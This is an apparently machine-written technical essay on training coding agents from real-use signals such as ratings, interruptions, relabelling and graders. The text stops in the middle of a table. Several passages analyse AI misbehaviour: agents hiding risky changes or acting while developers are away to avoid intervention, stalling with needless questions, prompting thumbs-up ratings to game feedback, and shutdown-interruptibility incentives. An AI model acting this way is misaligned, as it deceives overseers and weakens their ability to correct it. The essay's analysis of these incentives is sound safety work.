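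What people delegate changes quickly. In SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that the agent wrote practically all the committed code in under 20% of sessions in February 2026 and in over 50% some months later. The dataset also changed between its April and September releases, growing from 205 repositories to 707, while Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Between the same releases, the share of agent code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The agents may have improved, and the new developers may also have brought different tasks, but these totals can't separate the two effects. About 16% of all sessions still come from a single repository, which holds the logging tool's own code.

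### Accounts that companies may not train on

The makers of three widely used coding agents leave most business customers out of training by default. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company trains on Claude Code sessions from personal accounts if the user's model-improvement setting is on. Anthropic introduced this choice in August 2025. Existing users saw a pop-up with the setting already switched on, while new users chose at sign-up, according to Mint's *Claude AI will train on your personal conversations by default*.

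Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has used data from personal Copilot accounts unless the user opts out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts business plans. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on code, prompts and actions in the editor when a setting called Privacy Mode is off. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, teams have the mode on by default, and administrators can stop members from switching it off.

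| Product | Accounts the company may train on | Left out by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Free, Pro and Max, with the setting on | Team, Enterprise, API and government customers |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+, unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise customers |
| Cursor | Any with Privacy Mode off | Teams |

The companies don't currently publish how much use these terms exclude. According to an older version of Cursor's *Security* page, more than 50% of users had Privacy Mode on. Some employers add their own restrictions. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use a personal Copilot plan on university code only if they switch off training and get written approval first.

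The missing users are therefore mostly people working on their employers' private code. It isn't clear whether agents do better or worse for them. Baumann and colleagues point out that agents may struggle more with undocumented old code but less with well-organized internal libraries. GitHub has partly filled this gap by also training on data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models starting April 2026* reports that this raised acceptance rates in internal testing. Those employees work on private code, but a model trained on their sessions may still do badly on other companies' code, such as a bank's thirty-year-old payment system.

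According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also train on a business customer's session if the customer clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or reports a bug. For customers who have not otherwise agreed to share data, the sample therefore includes only sessions that someone felt strongly enough to rate or report.

### Work that leaves no traceable result

Many sessions that researchers have permission to use can't be connected to an outcome. In the OpenHands data, only 5,349 segments (4%) have a label for code survival and 9,750 (6%) have one for merging. Wang and colleagues set aside some of the labelled segments for testing, which left survival labels on only 2.8% of the training segments. Every test segment has a merge label, so the tests can't measure how well a model trained on this data judges the unlabelled work.

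Wang and colleagues assigned a commit to a segment only if they had clear evidence, such as a message in the agent's tool output that it had created the commit, and left ambiguous cases unlabelled. This avoids crediting the agent with someone else's code, but it also affects which users appear in the data. A developer who reads the invoice fix, likes it and commits it by hand may leave no such evidence. Telling the agent to commit its own work does leave evidence, and people probably do that more often when they already trust the agent.

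SWE-chat records more about authorship, but Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously link only 47.7% of sessions to specific committed lines, because sessions and commits don't match one to one. Agent code can also become hard to trace when a person rewrites it. In an audit of 100 deletions of agent code, 8 left similar code in the commit, but a line comparison would count the agent's code as completely lost.

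Deleting old logs also breaks the link between a transcript and its later outcome. Anthropic normally keeps business customers' Claude Code data for 30 days. Among merged lines that people later changed, the median time to the first change was 40 days, so the transcript would often be gone by then.

### Missing at random, or not

Even when a company can trace every session, most users don't say how it went. Google's developers, for example, rated only 0.6% of their agent's turns. How much this matters depends on why the ratings are missing.

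Statisticians call an outcome missing completely at random if the chance of recording it is the same for every case. A weaker condition, missing at random, holds if that chance depends only on things the company has recorded for all cases. For instance, users might rate code changes more often than answers to questions, but rate good and bad work of each kind equally often. An outcome is missing not at random if the chance of recording it still depends on the outcome itself after the company accounts for everything it has recorded. This happens with ratings if angry users are more likely to leave one than satisfied users with the same kind of task.

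Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, each for a different user, and succeeds at 700. Users rate 2% of the successes and 10% of the failures, always accurately. The company receives 14 good ratings and 30 bad ones, so its data shows a success rate of 32% instead of 70%. The general rule is:

good ratings ÷ bad ratings = (successes ÷ failures) × (rating rate after success ÷ rating rate after failure)

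Here that is 14/30 = (700/300) × (2%/10%). The error depends only on the ratio between the two rating rates, so raising them to 20% and 100% would still give 32%. A million tasks would also give 32%, with a much narrower and more misleading margin of error.

If the ratio stays fixed, ratings can still show which of two versions is better. An agent that succeeded at 800 of the tasks would get 16 good ratings and 20 bad ones, or 44% good, which correctly ranks it above the first. But suppose the first agent stays the same and its satisfied users start rating twice as often, perhaps because the company has moved the button. The company now receives 28 good ratings and the same 30 bad ones, so the figure rises from 32% to 48%. Anyone who corrected the figure using the original ratio would conclude that the true success rate had risen from 70% to 82%.

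The agent can cause this change itself. If some of its replies end by inviting happy users to click the thumbs-up button, those replies will get more good ratings even though the work is no better. Training the agent to increase its share of good ratings will then make the invitation more common.

### Weighting by the chance of being observed

If outcomes are missing at random, a company can correct the bias by giving more weight to the kinds of task whose outcomes it rarely learns. Suppose the 1,000 tasks consist of 600 code changes, of which 480 succeed, and 400 questions, of which 220 succeed. The company learns the outcome of 20% of the code changes and 5% of the questions, regardless of whether they succeeded. It therefore sees 96 successes among 120 code changes and 11 among 20 questions, a raw success rate of 76%.

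Inverse probability weighting weights each observed case by 1 divided by its chance of being observed. Each code change counts as 1/0.20 = 5 cases and each question as 1/0.05 = 20. The weighted successes are 96 × 5 + 11 × 20 = 700 out of a weighted total of 1,000, which gives the correct success rate of 70%.

The method depends on knowing those chances. In the ratings example, weights of 50 for good ratings and 10 for bad ones would also recover 700 successes and 300 failures. But to calculate these weights, the company would need to know how often successful users rate, and it can't know that without knowing which silent users succeeded. It can see only that 4.4% of all users rated. If it gives every rating the same weight, the estimate stays at 32%.

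Weighting also works only if every kind of case has some chance of appearing in the data. If business work differs in ways that personal Copilot accounts never show, weighting those accounts can't make them represent business customers. When a kind of case has only a tiny chance of appearing, the few that do appear get huge weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

### Modelling why users respond

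The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for outcomes that are missing not at random. His selection model has one equation for the outcome, such as satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100, and another for whether the user gives a rating. The model assumes that the unexplained parts of the two equations follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For users with the same recorded characteristics, this gives:

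average among raters = average among all users + ρσλ

Here ρ is the correlation between the two unexplained parts, and σ is the standard deviation of satisfaction. ρ is negative if unhappy users are more likely to rate. λ depends only on the share of users who rate. It is about 2.06 if 5% do, 1.40 if 20% do, and zero if everyone does.

Suppose a company shows a more prominent rating request to a random half of its users. Among users who see the usual request, 5% respond and their average rating is 57.6. Among those who see the prominent one, 20% respond and their average is 61.6. The two halves are equally satisfied overall, so the 4.0-point gap comes from who responds. λ falls by about 0.66 between the usual request and the prominent one, so ρσ is about 4.0 / −0.66, or −6. At a 20% response rate λ is 1.40, so that group's average is about 6 × 1.40 = 8.4 points too low, and the estimate for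 all users is 70.

This requires something that changes whether people rate without changing how satisfied they are or what score they give. A random request to rate is a good candidate unless it annoys people. The assumption of a bell-shaped distribution is harder to defend, because the company has observed only response rates between 5% and 20%, and the model relies on the assumed shape to extrapolate from 20% to 100%. Outcomes recorded only as yes or no need a related model with similar assumptions.

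### Asking the silent users

Random follow-up needs fewer assumptions because it collects some of the missing outcomes. In the original example, 956 users gave no rating, and 686 of them had succeeded. The company picks 100 of the 956 at random and finds out what happened, perhaps by calling them. If 72 succeeded, it estimates that 688 of the 956 did. Adding the 14 good ratings gives 702 out of 1,000, or 70%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 79%. These 100 follow-ups are more useful here than a million voluntary ratings, which would still leave out the users who don't rate.

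The company has to reach nearly all of the people it picks, or the same problem returns. If only 60 of the 100 answer and 43 of those report success, anywhere from 43 to 83 of the 100 could have succeeded. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 43% to 81%, even before allowing for sampling error.

Claude Code sometimes shows users a survey about how the session is going. Organizations can set the probability that it appears, but users can dismiss it, so showing it at random doesn't produce a random sample of answers. A second question may ask for permission to look at the transcript. Anthropic's terms rule out training on either the answers or the transcripts, so the survey can help measure the agent but can't serve as a training reward.

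### Bounds without a model

A company that doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still calculate bounds on the success rate. It is 1.4% (14 in 1,000) if all 956 silent users failed, and 97% (970 in 1,000) if they all succeeded. The gap between these bounds equals the share of outcomes missing, so adding users won't narrow it unless a larger share of them respond.

These bounds are too wide to help choose between agents, but they show how much any narrower answer depends on assumptions. The table gives the results of adding assumptions to the same 44 ratings.

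| Assumption about who rates | Possible success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% to 97% |
| Failures draw ratings at least as often as successes | 32% to 97% |
| Failures draw ratings 1 to 10 times as often | 32% to 82% |
| Failures draw ratings exactly 5 times as often | 70% |

A modest follow-up survey could justify something like the third row. The last row is correct only because the example was built that way.

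Baumann and colleagues apply similar reasoning to SWE-chat. Its logs reach the public repository only with a commit, so a session never enters the data if the developer throws away everything the agent did. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. The researchers calculated what the average would be if some share of all sessions were missing from the data because developers had abandoned them, and each deserved a score of zero.

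| Share of all sessions missing and scored zero | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Scoring every abandoned session as zero is also harsh, since a developer may discard the code but learn from it where the bug is. If 20% of sessions were missing and deserved 40 on average, the overall figure would be 66.6. Missing sessions also affect the measure of code survival. If a fifth of all agent-written code was in unlogged sessions and none of it was committed, the share reaching a commit would be 47.5% instead of 59.4%.

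### When badly served users leave

An agent's failures can also drive users away, which changes whose outcomes are recorded. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks for 500 users who build new websites, and on 40% of tasks for 500 users who maintain old business software. Each month, 5% of the website builders and 20% of the maintainers leave, and nobody joins. After six months, 368 website builders and 131 maintainers remain. If everyone brings the same number of tasks, the recorded success rate has risen from 60% to 69%, although the agent is no better at either kind of work.

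Training on the later data makes this worse. Maintainers now supply 26% of the tasks instead of half, so an update that makes the agent better at website tasks and slightly worse at maintaining old software will look like an improvement. If the company releases it, more maintainers leave and the next round of data contains even fewer of their failures.

How fast this happens will depend on the product. Among Google's developers, sentiment toward the agent only weakly predicted whether they kept using it, perhaps because they had reasons to stay with the company's own tool. People who pay for their own subscription can switch more easily. After a bad experience, users can also keep using the product but opt out of having their data used for training.

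A company could weight the remaining users to match the original half-and-half mix, which would bring the figure in the example back to 60%. This works only if the maintainers who stayed had about the same results as those who left. If the agent did worst for the ones who left first, the weighted figure will still be too high, and the company would have to contact former customers to find out by how much.

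## What can an agent learn from being interrupted or taken over?

An intervention happens when a person stops, corrects or takes over from an agent during a run, whereas ratings, merges and renewals come after the agent has finished the work. Suppose the agent fixing the invoice bug has taken 24 actions when the developer sees that it is about to recalculate invoices that customers have already received. The developer stops it, edits the query to cover only unsent invoices, and lets the agent continue.

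The interruption points to the 24th action, or one shortly before it, as the mistake. If the developer had waited and then rejected the finished work, a trainer would know only that something went wrong in perhaps 60 actions. The interruption therefore makes credit assignment, or working out which action caused the failure, much easier. The edited query also shows what the agent should have done, which a score can't show. When a developer only presses stop, the trainer learns roughly when the agent went wrong but not what it should have done instead.

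### Copying the person who takes over

The simplest way to learn from human actions is to record experts at work and train a policy to predict what they do next, which roboticists call behavioral cloning. But experts rarely get into the trouble that a learner does, so the recordings don't show how to get out of it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this problem and proposes a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

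Suppose a policy picks the wrong action 0.1% of the time in situations that experts reach, and each run has 100 actions. After one mistake, it may be in an unfamiliar situation and get every remaining action wrong. If the penalty for each action is at most 1, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, where T is the number of actions and ε is the error rate. In this example, that limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10. Doubling the run to 200 actions quadruples the limit to 40.

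DAgger collects expert advice about the situations the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the policy run and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, the limit becomes uTε plus a constant. The error rate ε is now measured in the situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3 and the error rate is again 0.1%, uTε is 0.3 for 100 actions and 0.6 for 200.

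This guarantee is only useful if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A developer can undo an edit to the wrong file in a minute. If the agent has emailed wrong invoices to 400 customers, nobody can undo that, so u may be as large as T, which would eliminate the advantage over plain imitation.

DAgger also asks people, while they are not in control, to say what they would do. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this makes the answers worse, because drivers rely on feeling how the car responds. In its human-gated version, a person watches the learner, takes over when it gets into an unsafe situation, steers back to safety and hands control back. Only the person's actions during these recoveries become new training data. The researchers taught a policy to weave a car between stationary vehicles. In simulation, it learned faster than with DAgger to stay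 on the road and avoid collisions. DAgger became unstable in later rounds as the learner gained more control.

Kelly and colleagues note that their method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly spot danger and react. A driver sees at once that the car is drifting off the road. A developer may notice a wrong file name scrolling past, but finding a flaw in the code's date logic can take an hour of reading, and by then the agent has finished.

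### Learning from the moment alone

People can often tell that something is going wrong without knowing how best to correct it. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, but a car that copied this would learn to brake late. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the decision to intervene as the reward. The action just before an intervention receives a reward of −1, and every other action receives 0.

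Reinforcement learning then estimates how much penalty tends to follow each action, giving less weight to later penalties. If the weight falls by 10% per step, an action that always leads to an intervention five steps later has a value of about −0.59. The car can therefore learn to slow down well before the driver would have to brake.

The method requires people to intervene when the agent's actions are bad, but their corrections don't have to be good. Luo and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot hand that rotates a pen, using simulated experts of different skill. In the table, a score of 100 represents the best reference expert.

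| Expert's own score | RLIF, interventions follow bad actions | RLIF, interventions at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

The agent did far better than the weaker experts who supervised it when interventions followed bad actions. With random interventions, its average score was 35, below the 54 for plain imitation.

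The simulated experts were unusual because a separate model decided when they should step in, so they could judge the learner well even if they were clumsy at the task. The results got worse when the researchers made that model less accurate. But the method also worked with a real person supervising a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts after seven.

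### Combining corrections with outcomes

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combines human corrections with a score for the whole attempt. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and a second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action gets the label "positive" if it improves the predicted outcome by more than a set threshold, and "negative" otherwise. When a human operator takes over, the operator's actions always get the "positive" label. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels, and the robot then runs with the label set to "positive".

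For box assembly, each of two rounds added 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions. Boxes finished per hour dropped after the first round but rose to twice the starting rate after the second. On espresso and the harder laundry task, training on data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

These results don't show how much the corrections contributed. The robot's successes per hour at folding T-shirts and shorts also rose 50% after two rounds without corrections. In a stricter shirt-folding test, also without corrections, it reached a 97% success rate. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mostly help with large mistakes and with finding solutions the robot would not try. Taking over disrupts the run, operators are inconsistent, and their corrections don't teach the robot to work faster.

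Counting every correction as positive assumes that the operator always knows better than the agent. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) keeps this rule when it adapts the method to a humanoid shop robot. The rule would be riskier for a coding agent. A robot operator takes over to rescue the task, but a developer may take over because they want to release the invoice fix themselves. If the trainer labels that release as the correct action for the agent, the agent learns to release code without waiting for the developer.

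### How often people stop coding agents

The most data on interruptions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code. A turn here is one stretch of work by the agent, ending when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about 10 past sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted around 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions.

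People may interrupt the agent more as they come to trust it because they stop using its permission prompts. By default, Claude Code asks before running a command or changing a file. A new user can refuse a bad action at that prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent to stop it. The interruption rate can therefore rise even if the agent makes the same mistakes and users catch just as many. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks. These users also chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

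Anthropic employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so a better agent probably explains part of the drop. But Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, and the employees may also have learned when not to intervene.

In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users even though these developers were early adopters. The rate may be this low because the typical turn lasted about 20 seconds, compared with 45 in Anthropic's data, which left users less time to interrupt. Written pushback after the turn was ten times as common as interruption. Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while SWE-chat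 found the opposite, with questions in only about 3% of turns. The samples evidently differ enough that a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence about the agent.

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their likely reason. The table lists the common reasons Anthropic published, which cover about two-thirds of the total. The last column is a judgement about what a trainer could infer from each.

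| Why the person interrupted | Share | Was the agent at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Often, though the user may have left something out |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Usually |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | No |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | No |

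If a trainer scored every interruption −1, at least 19% of those penalties would punish the agent when it had done nothing wrong. Some users in the third row stopped the agent because it had already helped them.

### Why silence is not approval

Like merge and revert rates, the interruption rate depends on how many mistakes the agent makes and how closely people look for them. If a developer starts answering email during half of the agent's turns, the rate falls by about half, just as it would if the agent made half as many mistakes.

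Asking for permission doesn't solve this, because people tire of answering. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts, and many stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The log records considered and reflexive approvals identically. People also supervise less as the work gets harder. In Anthropic's autonomy study, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones.

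An inattentive supervisor affects some of the training methods above more than others. HG-DAgger takes no new examples from the stretches where nobody intervenes, so inattention reduces the amount of data but doesn't label bad actions as good. Amin and colleagues rely on whether the attempt succeeded. RLIF is affected most, because an action that draws no intervention scores 0, the best score available. An agent working while the developer is at lunch would get that score for every action. A trainer could reduce the problem by using only turns where the developer was evidently watching, for example because they were scrolling through the output.

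Another option is to predict when an attentive person would have stepped in. Kelly and colleagues did a simple version of this for their car. They trained several neural networks on the same task and measured how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over. They used the average disagreement from the last quarter of the takeovers as a threshold for when to distrust the policy.

Claude Code's auto mode does something similar for a coding agent. A model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, then blocks actions the user has not authorized. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions. Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, and it could be higher because Anthropic had tuned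 part of the system on the same cases. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison discussed a newer figure of 11%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized that an action was dangerous but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, "clean up the PR" does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic uses this model to block actions, and its mistakes would matter more if a trainer used the blocks as penalties. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the model would catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six penalties would be mistaken. Those mistakes are tolerable when the model only blocks actions, since the agent can usually find another way to do the task, but as penalties they would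 teach an agent to avoid a lot of legitimate work.

### When an agent learns to avoid being stopped

An agent that loses reward when people intervene can avoid interventions by making fewer mistakes, but also by hiding a risky change among routine ones or making it while the developer is away. It can also delay acting by asking needless questions, as Cursor's Composer came to do.

An agent can learn to avoid interruption even without an explicit penalty because, as *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out, it also receives less reward when someone ends its run early. Leaving interrupted runs out of training only partly solves this problem. The remaining runs include ones where the agent made the same mistake and nobody noticed, and if those runs ended well, training will reinforce the mistake.

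Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked which learning rules avoid this problem. They wanted an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it ends up with a policy that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again.

The answer depends on how the rule values an action. Suppose the invoice agent can correct the customer database openly or through a background script that the developer won't see. The open route is worth 10 if the agent can finish it, but half the time the developer steps in and makes the agent do something slower, worth 2. The hidden route is always worth 8. Two standard rules value the open route differently:

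| Rule | What it uses to value a step | Value of the open route | Route the agent learns to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available next | 10 | Open |
| Sarsa | The action that actually comes next | (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 | Hidden |

Q-learning ignores the interruption because finishing the job was still the best action available, even though the developer didn't allow it. Sarsa learns from the action actually taken, so interruptions lower the value it assigns to the open route. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes Sarsa safe as well, by valuing the step according to the action the agent would have chosen itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarizes the idea roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

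Many language-model agents are instead trained with policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, the method that compares eight attempts at the same bug. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), these methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

Even for Q-learning, the result depends on several conditions. An interruption has to replace the agent's action for a while and then let the run continue, because ending the run would take away reward the agent could otherwise have earned. The agent also has to keep exploring. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that people therefore can't interrupt it all the time at first, and that the chance of an interruption taking effect may approach certainty only in the limit. Optimal behavior is guaranteed only in the long run, so a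 company that releases a new version every five hours can't rely on the result. The proof also covers only what an agent learns from its rewards, and a language model may already have read about people switching off AI systems.

The result also doesn't help when the interruption is part of the reward. RLIF uses the same family of off-policy methods as Q-learning, but its −1 penalty for interventions makes avoiding them the whole objective. This is why the car learns to slow down before the driver has to brake. For a robot arm that has to fit a peg into a hole, the only practical way to avoid interventions is to do the job well. A coding agent has more ways to avoid them, and well-hidden mistakes earn the same reward as good work.

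Imitating corrections creates less of this pressure because it never rewards the agent for going uninterrupted, but unlike RLIF, it doesn't learn from the actions that led to the trouble. Another approach is to penalize mistakes instead of interruptions. A reviewer would check each interrupted action and give it −1 only if it was wrong, so the agent would lose nothing when a developer stops it to take the next step themselves. The reviewer would also check a random 5% of uninterrupted actions and give each mistake −20. The average penalty for a mistake the developer misses would then be 5% × 20 = 1, the same as for one the developer stops. The agent would therefore gain nothing by hiding a mistake from the developer, provided the reviewer can find it.

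## Can finished runs be graded or relabelled afterwards?

People interrupt few runs, and most runs end without a merge, a rating or any other outcome that a trainer could use. A trainer can still learn from these runs by relabelling or grading them. Relabelling changes the request so that a run that failed at one task counts as a success at another. In grading, a model reads the finished run and scores it. Either method can produce a training signal for almost every run, but the trainer depends on how accurately a program or model interprets what happened.

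### Hindsight Experience Replay

A hockey player who shoots wide to the right has missed, but has also shown how to score in a net placed further right. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this observation into a training method. Their policy takes a goal as part of its input. The agent receives −1 for every step on which it hasn't met the goal and 0 once it has, so an agent that never succeeds gets the same score whatever it does. The method works around this as follows:

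1. Pick a goal and let the agent attempt it.
2. Store every step of the attempt with the original goal and reward.
3. Pick another goal that the attempt did reach, such as the puck's final position.
4. Store the same steps again under that goal, with the rewards recalculated.
5. Train on a random mix of everything stored.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on an agent that flips one switch at a time until a row of switches matches a random pattern. Forty switches have about a trillion patterns, so an agent flipping at random would practically never see a success. A standard learning method could handle at most 13 switches alone, but it handled 50 with relabelling. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects. It learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it.

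Relabelling worked best when the new goals were states that the agent reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight relabelled copies of each original step. With more than eight copies, performance fell because too little of the data still had the original goals.

Relabelling a run with a new goal assumes that the world would have responded to the agent's actions in the same way under that goal, as when a puck slides the same way wherever the net is. It also requires a program that can determine which goal a state satisfies. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that relabelled runs are off-policy, because the agent would have acted differently if it had been given the new goal. This makes them harder to use with methods such as GRPO, which are designed for fresh attempts at the task.

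### Relabelling for language agents

A simple program can't work out which request a failed coding run would have satisfied, so a language model has to propose one. *AgentHER* (2026) accepts a proposed request only if the tool results in the run support every factual claim in it and two model judges are each confident that the run fulfils it. Otherwise, it discards the run. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robots. During training, a model that can process images relabels failed runs, often as completing part of the intended task, such as putting one of several objects in a bowl.

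In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) rewrite the run as well as the goal. In one of their tests, an agent searched four rooms for a grey key and failed to pick it up, but saw a grey star on the way. The language model added a short route to the star to the agent's notes, where the agent could look it up when someone later asked for the star. The method doesn't change the agent's weights. It raised the average reward 80% above that of an agent without notes.

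A rewritten run describes steps that nobody has carried out, so it may not work. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of its rewritten routes, and it reached the goal with 34. Two of the failures came from impossible steps and four from the agent not following the route. In a second test, the agent had to question simulated colleagues. It was slightly less accurate with this method than when it wrote itself general advice, but it needed fewer messages than an agent without notes.

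### Asked for one fix, completed another

Suppose the agent has to correct the due dates on the invoices. It takes 60 actions, decides that the cause is a time-zone conversion, and repairs that. The due dates are still wrong because they come from another function. But payments made late on the last day of a month used to appear in the wrong monthly report, and now they appear in the right one. A trainer could relabel the run like this:

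1. Keep the original run with a score of 0 for the invoice request.
2. Run all the project's tests on the code from before and after, and find that a test of the monthly report now passes.
3. Have a model write the request that the run would have satisfied: "Late payments on the last day of the month show up in the wrong report."
4. Apply the change to a clean copy and check that it fixes the report without breaking anything else.
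5. Add the run to the training data as a success at the new request.

If all eight attempts at the invoice bug had failed, the agent would have learned nothing from them under GRPO. Relabelling gets one successful example out of the group. But if only 15 of its 60 actions contributed to the report fix, the other 45 would teach the agent to search the invoice code when somebody has a problem with a report. A model could cut those 45 actions, as in Hu and colleagues' method, but the trainer would then have to run the shortened version to see whether it still works.

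### When relabelling misleads

Relabelling chooses a run's goal after the result is known, so it also counts lucky results as successes. Suppose that of 1,000 failed runs, 10 repair a different fault from the one assigned, and another 50 end with an unreliable test passing by chance. A trainer who compares test results from before and after each run will find 60 successes, 50 of them false. Repeating the tests several times would catch most of the false ones.

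Luck outside the code is harder to detect. Suppose an agent emails a supplier, and 10% of such emails get a reply within an hour. If the trainer relabels only those runs with the goal "get a reply within an hour", every example of that goal is a success, and the agent will learn that an email always gets a quick reply. To correct this, the trainer has to include the runs that got no reply within an hour, labelled with the same goal.

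Relabelling can also produce goals nobody has. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) takes failed arithmetic runs and changes the target in the prompt to the number the model reached. This makes sense if the task is to combine 3, 5 and 8 into 55, because a run that reaches 23 is a correct solution for a target of 23. But if a model answers 398 to "What is 17 × 24?", changing the target to 398 would teach it to repeat its mistake.

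A robot may usefully put a box almost anywhere on a table, but most possible states of a software project are useless. If an agent deletes a failing test, the run can be relabelled as a success at "delete this test", but few developers would make that request. Even sensible relabelled goals may be too easy. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the method still relies on the agent sometimes getting close to the real goal by chance. An agent that can't get far into a large database migration will only collect examples of small edits.

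### How OpenHands' critic grades a run

A grader keeps the original request and estimates how well the run met it. Wang and colleagues trained one, which they call a critic, on their OpenHands data, in which each segment runs from a user's message until the agent declares that it has finished. Where they could trace commits to a segment, they calculated its code survival at the merge:

survival = lines from the segment's commits that remain in the merged change ÷ all lines those commits added or modified

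If the invoice fix has two commits, one with 65 of its 80 lines remaining and the other with 5 of its 20, its survival is 70/100, or 0.7. A line counts as surviving only if the same text is in the same file, so moving a function to another file lowers the score. The revert two weeks after the merge doesn't affect the score.

Few segments have such a label, so Wang and colleagues added 24 features, called rubrics, that a model can label in any segment from the transcript alone. Thirteen describe the agent's behavior, including misunderstanding the request, skipping tests and repeating a failed action three or more times. Nine describe the user's next message, including its sentiment and whether it asks the agent to undo the work, and two describe technical failures. OpenAI's o3 labelled the features without seeing whether the code was merged or survived.

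The team then trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict both the rubrics and success. Training corrects the model's rubric predictions on every segment, but its success predictions only on segments with an outcome label. The hope is that learning to spot skipped tests in 150,000 segments will help the model learn to predict success from fewer outcome labels. The team kept 1,547 of the 151,837 real segments for testing and added 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym to the training data. The finished critic labels a segment in about one second, compared with 17 for o3.

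The table shows the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between segments with and without some of these features. Success means passing the tests for segments from the two benchmarks, and a good recorded outcome for those from real use.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
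| Misunderstood intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Repeating a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| User asks to remove or revert work | n/a | n/a | −13 |

Faults that strongly predicted failure on the benchmarks were only weakly related to outcomes in real use. Repeating a failed action was even associated with better outcomes, though the repetition itself is unlikely to help. Users may repair the agent's work in later segments, or the segments with a traceable outcome may be unusual.

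### How good is the critic?

Wang and colleagues measured the critics by AUC, the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. They also had each critic choose the best of eight attempts at each SWE-bench problem, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. This test used only the 148 problems (out of 500) where some attempts passed and others failed.

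| What the critic learned from | AUC on real outcomes | Chosen attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
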